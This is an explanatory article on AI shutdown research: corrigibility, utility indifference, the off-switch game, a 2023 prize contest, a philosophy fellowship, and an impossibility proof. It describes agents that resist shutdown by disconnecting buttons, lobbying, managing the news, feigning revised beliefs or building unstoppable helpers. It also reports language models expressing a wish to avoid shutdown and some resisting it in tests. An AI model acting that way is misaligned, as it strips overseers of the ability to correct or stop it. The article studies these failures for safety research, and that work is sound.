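# Prize contests and academic philosophers in AI shutdown research since 2023

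## The shutdown problem before 2023

The shutdown problem is an open problem in AI safety about how to build a capable artificial agent that people can always turn off and that is still useful while it is on. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley splits it into three demands. The agent must shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, it must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it must otherwise pursue goals competently. Simple machines can easily meet the first or second demand, but it is hard to meet all three with an agent that understands what the button does and could interfere with it.

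A group of AI safety researchers gave the shutdown problem its standard form in 2014 and 2015, and a small technical literature followed. Starting in 2023, decision theorists and other academic philosophers began working on it, some of them through a prize contest. Their work builds on the earlier results and on a few concepts from decision theory.

### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

Suppose a library gives an agent the single job of cataloguing books, and the agent counts each catalogued book as one unit of utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goal. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. In the morning the agent can take one preparatory action. At noon the librarians either press its shutdown button or don't, and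 the agent puts the chance of a press at 50%. It catalogues 100 books in the afternoon if they leave it running and none if they press the button.

Leaving the button alone is therefore worth 50 books in expectation. Suppose the agent can also disconnect the button, but doing so takes time in which it could have produced 10 books. Disconnecting is then worth 90 books for certain, so the agent does it, without having been given a survival instinct or needing any feelings about being shut down. (Words like "want" are shorthand in this literature. Thornley requires only that the agent act as if it wanted something.) If the chance of a press were below 10%, disconnecting the button would lose more books in expectation than it saved, and the agent would leave it alone. But part of what makes an agent capable is that it can tamper with the button without losing much time.

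Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had both pointed out by 2012 that an agent can achieve most goals better if it is around to work on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Alexander Turner and colleagues later gave the idea a mathematical form, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains with a small maze. The agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a state in which it stays off forever. The rooms lead to further states, but the off state leads only to itself, so agents that plan well tend to avoid it because it closes off options. This gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown but does not show that it will. David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals, and one of them could be respect for what people want.

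### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the worry into a formal problem. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI, and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They released the report in October 2014, the date of the announcement in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), and presented it at a workshop the following January. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, and they ask at least four things of it:

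1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

The shutdown button is a simplified version of this larger problem. Soares and colleagues wanted a case small enough to prove results about, and did not expect anyone to build the button into a real machine.

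They also wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, so they rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to look for ways of doing so that the penalty's definition of "deception" misses. Even if the search fails, they argue, a design that leads the agent to run it is already flawed. They compare adding penalties to repairing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

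The formal problem is to combine two utility functions into a single function $U$. The first, $U_N$, describes the agent's normal job, and the programmers may have got it wrong. The second, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. The combined function must meet five conditions. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down once someone presses the shutdown button, no incentive to prevent a press, and no incentive to cause one. It must favour building other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it must lead the agent to maximise $U_N$.

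The simplest combination rewards the library agent for books if nobody presses the button, and gives it a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down if somebody does. Leaving the button alone is worth half of 100 plus half of $c$, while disconnecting it is worth 90, so the agent disconnects the button whenever $c$ is below 80. If $c$ is above 100, the agent does better by making sure somebody presses the button. An agent that cannot reach the button itself might do something alarming enough to make the librarians press it. Soares and colleagues prove in general that too low a reward makes some ways of preventing a press worthwhile, and too high a reward makes some ways of causing one worthwhile.

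The library agent behaves safely when the reward is between 80 and 100. But this range shrinks as tampering gets easier (if the agent gives up one book instead of ten to disconnect the button, the lower edge rises to 98). The range also moves. If a second crate arrives and the afternoon is worth 200 books, a reward of 100 is much too low. The systems engineer Koen Holtman (2019) simulated a similar case in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. A factory agent earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, loses 2 for each one after that, and earns 1 for each electric car throughout. Given any lobbying power, the agent gave up some production to lobby for a later press. When Holtman varied the reward for electric cars after the press, the lobbying disappeared at exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied to have the button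 pressed sooner.

#### Utility indifference

Since no fixed reward stays right for long, Armstrong's idea was to let the reward adjust itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, describes the aim as a switch that the AI wants to keep in working order but wants neither to press nor to block. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives $U_N$ if nobody presses and $U_S$ plus a correction term if somebody does. The correction depends on the agent's first action, $a$:

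$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

The first part compensates the agent for everything it would have expected to achieve had it stayed on. The second part subtracts whatever it expects to gain from the shutdown reward. Together they make the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed, whatever the agent does first. The library agent therefore expects 100 if it leaves the button alone and 90 if it disconnects it, so it leaves the button alone. It would do so even if disconnecting the button would lose it only one book. It also shuts down on command, because once the button is pressed the correction is a constant that no later action can change, and the agent can do no better than maximise $U_S$.

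The one extra term achieves a good deal. But before the button is pressed or left unpressed, the agent behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody will press it, which leads to two failures.

One failure concerns the things the agent builds. Suppose the library agent designs a robotic cart to fetch books, and adding a stop switch would take the time the agent needs for one book. The agent compares 100 books without the switch to 99 with it, and leaves the switch out. Even if $U_S$ includes a penalty of a thousand for a cart that keeps rolling after shutdown, the correction term rises by a thousand to compensate. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not accept even the smallest inconvenience to keep its creations stoppable, however bad the result is according to $U_S$. They thought this failure was the harder of the two to fix, because the method consists of compensating the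 agent.

They call the other failure managing the news. For example, an agent might get 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads. Since the agent evaluates everything on the supposition that the button stays unpressed, its expected utility with the arm is 10, so it builds the arm. The same reasoning gives an agent with no access to its button a reason to commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people will shut it down in just those cases. It also gives an agent a reason to try to influence anyone who would press the button on hearing what the agent considers good news.

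Soares and colleagues suspected that a different way of reasoning about what would happen if nobody pressed the shutdown button might fix the second failure, and later work partly supported this. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) reviewed a variant called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. An agent using it considers what it would achieve if something outside the situation had set the instruction one way or the other. Such an agent has reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building helpers that cannot be stopped, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. Carey and Everitt concluded that no algorithm yet met all the criteria of the 2015 paper.

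Holtman disagrees, and offers a design with proofs that it satisfies all five formal conditions, at least in worlds that contain nothing hostile enough to break the agent's safety layer. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Carey and Everitt used the four informal requirements, which are stricter. Holtman's later work also describes an agent that meets every formal condition and is still less corrigible than one would like, so the five conditions probably did not capture everything Soares and colleagues wanted. They noted that the fourth and fifth conditions are in tension, since it is unclear how much of its normal work an agent should give up to keep its creations stoppable. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, and admitted that they did not know what would replace it.

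### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, kept utility maximisation but changed what the agent knows. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility without being sure what the human values. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or press the off switch. If the robot thinks its action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human, acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to a human who knows which case holds and chooses rationally, the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 5 on average. Deferring helps because the human's decision gives the robot information about what the human values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than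 the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The incentive fades as the robot grows more certain or the human less reliable. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that a robot with private information can have reason to avoid shutdown even when the human is rational and the two share the same goal. The philosopher Sven Neth has criticised the original argument on other grounds. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes a limit that is more serious for the shutdown problem as Soares and colleagues posed it: the result needs an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Ryan Carey made a related argument in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017),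 that a shutdown button is a last resort for when something has gone wrong, so it should still work if the programmers made a mistake in the robot's initial beliefs or reward.

Not much more formal work followed. In a footnote, Thornley lists the "nascent literature" on the problem, including ten papers from before 2023. Seven of those appeared between 2015 and 2017, and the latest in 2021. The list is incomplete (it omits Holtman), but others also thought that little work had been done. In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organisers of a 2022 research contest wrote that they knew of only a handful of serious attempts at the shutdown problem or the contest's other topic. Holtman agreed in a comment on the announcement that "almost nobody is working on it", but said that the technical side was mostly solved and that the open question was how to make companies use the solutions. *Absolutist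 AI* (2023) describes research on corrigibility as having "reached something of an impasse", and the balancing act behind indifference as close to impossible.

### Preferences, lotteries and gaps

The philosophers who took up the shutdown problem in 2023 mostly started with preferences, which are more basic than utility functions. The difference matters because some agents have definite preferences that no utility function can describe.

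A trajectory is a full sequence of an agent's states and actions up to its shutdown, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A lottery assigns probabilities to possible trajectories. These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be mistaken. In the morning, the library agent chose between two lotteries. One gave an even chance of a short trajectory with no books or a long trajectory with 100 books. The other gave a long trajectory with 90 books for certain.

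Thornley starts with weak preference, which means ranking one lottery at least as high as another, and defines the other relations from it. An agent prefers X to Y, in the ordinary strict sense, if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, it has a preferential gap. In a companion piece, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley defines preference by behaviour, which is more convenient for engineers. There, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

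Two conditions on preferences come up constantly:

- **Transitivity:** if the agent weakly prefers X to Y, and weakly prefers Y to Z, then it weakly prefers X to Z.
- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.

Completeness means that the agent has no preferential gaps. An agent that maximises expected utility automatically satisfies both conditions, because it ranks lotteries by giving each one a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Soares and colleagues considered only agents of this kind.

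Indifference and a preferential gap can look the same in a single choice, since in both cases the agent might choose either option. A small improvement to one option distinguishes them, because any improvement to either option turns indifference into a preference. For example, someone offered two envelopes, each with three dollar bills inside, will not care which they get, but if a fourth bill is added to one envelope, they will take that one.

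Thornley illustrates a preferential gap with ice cream. On Monday the shop has pistachio and plain mint, and Thornley might choose either. On Tuesday it has pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and again he might choose either. On Wednesday it has only the two kinds of mint, and he reliably chooses the one with chips. He prefers mint with chips to plain mint, yet adding the chips did not make him prefer the mint to pistachio. No assignment of utilities can reproduce this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as each kind of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint. The pattern does not violate Transitivity, which applies only where there are weak preferences, and he has none between pistachio and either kind of mint.

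These everyday gaps have limits. If the shop put raisins in the mint, Thornley would take the pistachio. But a gap can survive changes that would end indifference. With a shutdown reward of exactly 100, the library agent was indifferent between a short trajectory that ended in shutdown and a long one with 100 books, and a single extra book would have made it prefer staying on. With a preferential gap between those two trajectories, the agent could have still lacked a preference after the extra book was added. Decision theorists had long been suspicious of such gaps, mainly because of the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than when it began.

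## The 2022–2023 contest and the philosophy fellowship

In November 2022 a small team called AI Alignment Awards opened two research contests, with advertised prizes of up to $100,000. One was about the shutdown problem and started from the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. The other was about goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, a robot that learned to shelve books in a library where all the novels had red covers might work just as fast in another library but sort the books by colour.

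Alignment researchers had run prizes before. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, drew 40 entries in its first round and only 10 in its fourth. A later contest on getting AI systems to report what they know drew 197 entries and paid out $274,000. The team behind AI Alignment Awards mainly wanted to find new people. An earlier call for suggestions, *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, describes the plan as a "talent search" and asks how to present the alignment problem to bright school and university students and to people with no background in machine learning. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* describes people who had never done alignment research as the "main target audience". The organisers hoped some of them would become promising researchers, but did not expect a newcomer to solve either problem. They also encouraged working alignment researchers to enter.

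### Rules, judges and money

An entry to the shutdown contest could propose a solution, define the problem more precisely, strengthen an existing approach or identify a new difficulty. Anyone proposing a solution had to explain how it dealt with the difficulties in the 2015 paper and how it might fail. Entrants submitted a summary of up to 500 words and could attach longer work. The organisers planned to ask entrants with promising summaries for more, so that people could get feedback before spending a lot of time on proofs or experiments.

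There were two rounds of judging. Under the rules posted at launch, which the organisers soon replaced, about ten undergraduate and graduate students would score the entries without knowing who had written them. Entries that scored at least 85 would go on to about five senior judges. Half of the score depended on how well an entry explained its contribution, a quarter on the understanding of the problem it showed, and a quarter on how well it set out its limitations.

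In the end, four people judged the first round, including Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student and first author of the paper behind the goal misgeneralization contest. The second-round judges were Richard Ngo of OpenAI, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, and Soares, the lead author of the 2015 paper that entrants were trying to get beyond.

The shutdown contest's organisers moved its deadline from 1 March to 1 May 2023. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that supports work on risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $75,000 over 18 months for the contest.

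### Objections at the launch

Much of the early criticism in the comments on the announcement was about the judges, who at that point were Ngo, Langosco, Soares and Wentworth. A commenter called Jan skimmed their publication records and counted one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, by Langosco. Jan expected the four to judge well but thought outsiders would conclude that alignment researchers had hundreds of thousands of dollars to spend and could not find one senior machine-learning researcher who took them seriously.

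Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, wrote that a contest with large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers even if the judging was fair. He conceded that the Inverse Scaling Prize raised some of the same concerns, though it had a more precise scoring scheme and a bigger panel.

The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who had thought hard about these two problems, and that few people had done so. They considered the panel reasonably well credentialed (Soares had more than 500 citations), though less so than a panel of eminent professors. They also wanted more precise criteria, but thought nobody had defined either problem well enough to write them. They added that established machine-learning researchers were not their main audience. Jan was not persuaded, and guessed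 that more than 60% of the people in Jan's lab would take the panel as a bad sign.

Koen Holtman, who had been publishing designs for corrigible agents since 2019, complained that an essay contest with undergraduates among its first judges should not call itself a research contest. He also associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would judge less radical proposals. The organisers explained that the 500 words were often only a first step and that students would screen entries only if a lot of them came in. Holtman said this made the contest look "less weird" and advised them to put the explanation on their home page. He volunteered as a judge, and they asked him to email them, but he was not among the final judges.

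Holtman's larger objection was to the contest's premise. He thought the technical problem was mostly solved, even for an AI with general human-level abilities, so he wanted essays about policy instead. When another commenter asked for evidence, he listed several kinds of method. Some were versions of Armstrong's indifference method with more careful mathematics. Holtman thought that Soares and colleagues had failed because their agent estimated what was likely given that nobody pressed the button, when it should have reasoned more like an agent with causal indifference. Other designs on his list stop and ask a supervisor when they are unsure, look only a short way ahead, or are not agents.

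Two commenters doubted that this amounted to a solution. Simon argued that an AI that can do things no human can yet do must search for ways to reach its goals, so a design that is safe because it is not an agent avoids the hard case. The other commenter had begun reading Holtman's 2019 paper and thought it might well solve the problem for utility functions. But this commenter argued that developers train their systems, and that the hard part is knowing what goals the training produces. The commenter thought "mostly solved" could be true of the mathematics and still mislead people about practice. Holtman answered that until such an AI exists, everybody's estimate of the practical difficulty is speculation, and that he was optimistic partly because he expected regulators to ban the most dangerous designs.

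That answer makes his practical claim depend heavily on a forecast about regulation. He made a stronger mathematical point, that MIRI had proved only that one approach fails and had no general impossibility result. The two highest-placed entries in the shutdown contest gave more general results.

### The winners

The organisers announced the results on 13 July 2023. They had received 118 entries across the two contests and awarded seven final prizes of between $5,000 and $16,000. The shutdown winners received $39,000 in all, and the goal misgeneralization winners $22,000. Honourable mentions were worth $1,000 each. The organisers counted five of these but listed six people, one of them anonymous. The total was at most about $67,000, less than the advertised top prize alone. The organisers had told entrants that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000, and that they would pay more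 only for exceptional work.

| Shutdown winner | Prize | Entry | Judge's comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Two theorems about why useful agents tend to interfere with the button, and a proposal to give agents incomplete preferences | Soares liked how it separates the problem into assumptions and asks which ones to weaken. He wanted it shorter, with more on what happens when an agent violates the standard axioms of utility theory. |
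| Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | A proof that no agent can meet two attractive conditions without having circular preferences | Soares called it "a fairly minimal impossibility result" and expected it to be useful for analysing other proposals. |
| Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Karina Nguyen | $6,000 | Tests of language models that other language models write | Ngo thought it a good start on automating such tests. He found the particular tests limited but the data useful. |
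| Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | A way to make shutdown valuable to the agent as a source of information | Ngo saw a step towards formalising an agent's incentives when it expects modification. He thought the idea would probably need ways to read a powerful model's beliefs. |

The judges were willing to reward understanding even without a workable solution. Thane Ruthenis wrote the top entry in the other contest. Wentworth wrote that its proposal "isn't particularly promising", but that Ruthenis had an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. None of the four shutdown winners wrote about Holtman's policy question.

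The 500-word limit mattered less than the critics had feared. Perez and colleagues entered a full research paper, and Thornley later said an updated explanation of his proposal was shorter than his contest entry, "but it's still pretty long".

Another, much broader contest that year received 135 submissions on when transformative AI might arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

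### Tests that language models write

Snyder's and Thornley's entries are about idealised agents, whereas Perez and colleagues studied existing language models. Researchers had usually paid people to write test questions for such models, which is slow and expensive, or looked for suitable questions in existing data. Perez and colleagues had a language model write them instead. In the simplest case, they instructed it to write yes-or-no questions about some trait. For more complicated formats, they used several stages, in which models wrote candidate questions and then filtered them. They produced 154 sets of questions this way. Paid raters judged the questions highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels.

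In the tests, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat a user's opinion back to the user. They also expressed more desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Another finding was that more of this training made models express stronger political views on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid shutdown. The shutdown result was worrying because developers use the method to make models behave better, and here it seemed to have the opposite effect.

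The tests measured what models say, and a model that says it would rather stay on may not act on that preference. Thornley cites the paper for a narrower point, that some models explained their answers by reasoning that shutdown would keep them from achieving their goals. The library agent disconnects its button for the same reason, but the models in these tests only stated it. Researchers have since tested behaviour as well. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for turning any trajectory into a shutdown test, and cites work by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which unfinished tasks led some leading language models to resist shutdown.

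Perez had advised the contest, so the organisers divided the prize among the three other authors.

### Shutdown as a way to learn

Nelson's idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an action can be valuable because it earns reward directly or because it gives the agent information that helps it earn more reward later. Nelson suggested making shutdown valuable for the second reason. After the agent shuts down, its overseers correct its beliefs about what they want and may then put it back to work. An agent that cares about how well its corrected successor does has a reason to accept shutdown.

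Suppose the library agent does not know whether the librarians want the books catalogued by subject or by author, and thinks the two equally likely. It has time to catalogue 100 books, but they are useful only if it uses the right system. If it guesses and carries on, it can expect 50 useful books. If it shuts down, the librarians tell it which system they want and restart it with enough time for 80 books. Shutting down produces more useful books on average, so the agent shuts down, even though it loses a fifth of its working time.

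Now suppose the agent is 90% sure that the librarians want the books catalogued by subject. Carrying on is worth 90, so it stays on. But if a librarian tells it to shut down, and it takes this advice as evidence that it may have the wrong system, its confidence might fall to 60%. Carrying on is then worth 60, so it shuts down. Nelson therefore wanted agents to learn in training that such advice is informative.

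The weakness is the same as in the off-switch game, where the robot defers to a human only while it is unsure what the human values. Nelson acknowledged that shutdown loses its value as information once the agent is certain of its reward function. But people most need to be able to turn off an agent that is certain of a wrong goal. Too much uncertainty is also a problem. When the library agent is only 50% sure, it would gain by getting itself shut down before anybody has asked, and an agent that solves the shutdown problem must not try to get its shutdown button pressed.

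Nelson also listed practical limitations. A large model's beliefs are hard to interpret and would be expensive to modify. Training would provide few examples of agents choosing to shut down. An agent might also pretend to have revised its beliefs so that its overseers would put it back to work, or it might lose trust in the whole process.

### The philosophy fellowship

While the contest was running, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was paying philosophers to work on AI safety full time. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks had founded the nonprofit, which does research and tries to bring more people into the field. CAIS says on its *About Us* page that it involved philosophers because the concepts of AI safety were still vague and philosophers' work is to clarify such concepts.

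*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers places from January to August 2023. Each fellow would get a $60,000 grant, student fees and help with housing. Professors could also take part, and one who did was Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, whom Rutgers University describes as a philosopher with interests ranging from language and religion to decision theory. Zhang explained in the comments on the announcement that fellows had to spend their working hours on the fellowship's research and do anything unrelated in their free time.

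The fellowship cost far more than the contest. Open Philanthropy recommended that CAIS receive $1,433,000 to cover the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness (making models harder to fool), and prizes at a machine-learning conference. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* dates the award to February 2023, a month after the fellowship was due to begin. At the end of the year, CAIS reported hosting a dozen philosophers for seven months and counted 21 research papers. Twelve grants of $60,000 would come to $720,000, about half of the award.

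The Center for AI Safety's web page for the programme, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, gives a slightly lower count of eighteen papers, on topics including corrigibility and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). The guest speakers were philosophers, including Hilary Greaves of Oxford and the decision theorist Lara Buchak, and AI researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

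The page also dates many of the drafts, several of which bear on shutdown:

- **20 February 2023:** Thornley, *There Are No Coherence Theorems*
- **12 May:** Simon Goldstein, *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*
- **31 May:** Goldstein, *Shutdown-Seeking AI*
- **14 June:** J. Dmitri Gallow, *Instrumental Convergence?*
- **19 July:** Mitchell Barrington, *Absolutist AI*
- **24 October:** Thornley, *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*

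Halfway through the fellowship, the fellows asked for comments from outside philosophy. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* collects their drafts on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. Fellows also received $50,000 to run a workshop with technical researchers.

Thornley had a second academic base at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford's philosophy faculty that Greaves used to direct. In *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of the research it wanted, the institute asked for rigorous models of how AI could cause a catastrophe and was equally open to careful arguments that the risks are small. An academic could therefore be taken seriously there for doubting the premises of the shutdown problem as well as for trying to solve it.

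### The journal issue

In June 2023 the fellowship called for papers for an issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, edited by Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks, with submissions due by 1 November. The journal accepted Thornley's paper in April 2024 and put it online that June, and the full issue followed in 2025. The Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 articles in the issue, totalling nearly 600 pages.

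Three articles are explicitly about shutdown: Thornley's paper on his theorems, *Shutdown-seeking AI* by Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, and Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed*. Others examine ideas that make shutdown look like a problem. Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin write about whether agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, and Adam Bales asks whether advanced AI would maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. The remaining articles cover topics from bias in machine learning to the welfare of AI systems. The opening article, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), defends this breadth, arguing that all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI should be judged on their merits, without arbitrary lines between them.

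The issue presented the shutdown problem to philosophers who do not read alignment forums. Thornley used it to argue for a branch of philosophy, constructive decision theory, that would work out how artificial agents should be designed to choose. He expected a solution to the shutdown problem to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that those conditions make the agent safe to shut down, and a way of training agents to meet them. He wrote that decision theorists have practice with the first two and could work with engineers on the third.

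The academic work continued after the fellowship ended. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of approaches to safety by D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini (2025), includes corrigibility among the areas where philosophers have contributed most or are well placed to contribute. In spring 2025 FIG, a part-time research programme, was recruiting postgraduates and specialists in decision and game theory for projects of five to ten hours a week.

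### What the contest and the fellowship caused

The fellowship's effect is easier to see than the contest's. Fellows were paid to work on AI safety for seven months, and their drafts came out during that time or soon after. At least four of the drafts became articles in the journal issue: Thornley's theorems, Goldstein's paper with Robinson, Gallow's paper (retitled *Instrumental divergence*) and one by William D'Alessandro on whether an AI that follows moral rules would be safe. The fellows were interested enough in AI to apply, so some of them might have written about it anyway, but it seems unlikely that they would have written so much in one year alongside their usual work.

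The contest's effects are harder to establish. It did not prompt the paper by Perez and colleagues, who had posted it by December 2022, only a month or so after the contest opened. It is more likely to have prompted Snyder's and Nelson's entries, which both answer its question directly, though either writer might have had the idea already. The contest also found fewer newcomers than its organisers hoped, at least among the shutdown winners. Perez was advising the project, and Thornley was writing about AI safety for the fellowship more than two months before entries closed.

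Goldstein's two drafts on corrigibility and Barrington's came out after the contest deadline, when there was no longer a prize to win. These philosophers may have picked up the topic from the contest, from Thornley or from their own reading of the 2015 paper.

The two influences overlap almost completely in Thornley's own work. The fellowship gave him time, and the contest gave him a specific question and a deadline. His entry contained two theorems and the October draft had three, so he kept working on the problem after winning. In the published paper, he thanks Soares and Wentworth, two of the contest's judges, and Hendrycks and Kirk-Giannini from the fellowship. He lists CAIS, AI Alignment Awards and a third funder, the Forethought Foundation, in a single sentence, without specifying what each one funded.

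## Maximilian Snyder's impossibility result

Soares and colleagues proved in 2015 that particular ways of combining two utility functions fail. Maximilian Snyder's contest entry covers a much wider range of designs, because it starts from the agent's preferences and assumes nothing about how the agent was built. Snyder sets out two conditions that a useful agent with a shutdown button should apparently meet, and proves that only an agent with circular preferences can meet both in every situation. He posted the entry on the forum LessWrong in May 2023, under the pen name Audere, as *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*.

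### The two conditions

Both conditions concern a choice between two actions, A and B, and refer to a utility function $U$ that describes the agent's normal job. The notation $A \succ B$ means that the agent prefers A to B.

- **Sane pure bets:** if A and B make shutdown equally likely, and A has the higher expected utility, the agent prefers A. In symbols, if $P(\text{shutdown} \mid A) = P(\text{shutdown} \mid B)$ and $E[U \mid A] > E[U \mid B]$, then $A \succ B$.
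- **Weak indifference:** if A has higher expected utility than B given shutdown, and also given no shutdown, the agent prefers A, whatever the two actions do to the chance of shutdown. In symbols, if $E[U \mid A, \text{shutdown}] > E[U \mid B, \text{shutdown}]$ and $E[U \mid A, \text{no shutdown}] > E[U \mid B, \text{no shutdown}]$, then $A \succ B$.

An agent needs something like sane pure bets to plan. Suppose the library agent can catalogue 20 books in the morning, and another 100 in the afternoon if nobody shuts it down at noon. It could instead bet on staying on by spending the morning sorting the crates, which yields no books by noon but 150 in the afternoon if it is still running. If the chance of shutdown is 50% either way, sorting yields 75 books on average and cataloguing yields 70. If the chance is 90%, sorting yields 15 and cataloguing 30. An agent that makes sane pure bets sorts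 the crates in the first case and catalogues in the second.

Weak indifference is about not interfering with the shutdown button. Suppose the agent can spend half the morning trying to persuade the librarians not to press it, which lowers the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%. The agent then ends the day with 10 fewer books whatever happens: 10 instead of 20 if the librarians shut it down, and 110 instead of 120 if they don't. Weak indifference therefore requires it to prefer cataloguing, because an agent that preferred to talk would be giving up books purely to change its chance of being shut down.

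Snyder ties both conditions to the 2015 paper. Weak indifference follows from one precise version of the requirement that an agent have no incentive to prevent or cause a button press. The sane pure bets condition follows from one precise version of the requirement that the agent otherwise do its normal job as well as it can.

Weak indifference would be a bad rule in most situations. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) retells a case from the decision theorist James M. Joyce, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you hadn't paid. But paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, so you should pay. Refusing would make sense only if you didn't care whether the windscreen got smashed, and weak indifference is supposed to give an agent that attitude towards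 shutdown.

### The proof

Snyder's example is about a war, but the event could be anything that designers want an agent to be indifferent to. Northland and Southland are fighting, and exactly one of them will win. The agent can profit by betting on the winner, and it must send its bet by courier to one of the countries. The courier argues for peace so eloquently that the king he visits will probably surrender, which leaves that country with only a 10% chance of winning. He also charges a fee, worth 0.1, for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting.

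The agent has four possible actions. In the table, the first letter is the country the courier visits and the second is the country the agent bets on.

| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NN | 10% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 90% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

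Four comparisons complete the proof:

1. The agent prefers NS to NN, by sane pure bets. The courier goes to Northland in both cases, so the odds of the war are the same, and NS is worth 0.8 against 0.1.
2. It prefers SS to NS, by weak indifference. Both are bets on Southland, but SS avoids the fee, so it is better by 0.1 whoever wins.
3. It prefers SN to SS, by sane pure bets. The odds are again the same, and SN is worth 0.8 against 0.1.
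4. It prefers NN to SN, by weak indifference, because NN is the same bet on Northland without the fee.

So the agent prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. Whichever action it chooses, it would prefer another. It is also vulnerable to a money pump, since it would pay a little for each switch and end up with the action it started from. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example of such an agent, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

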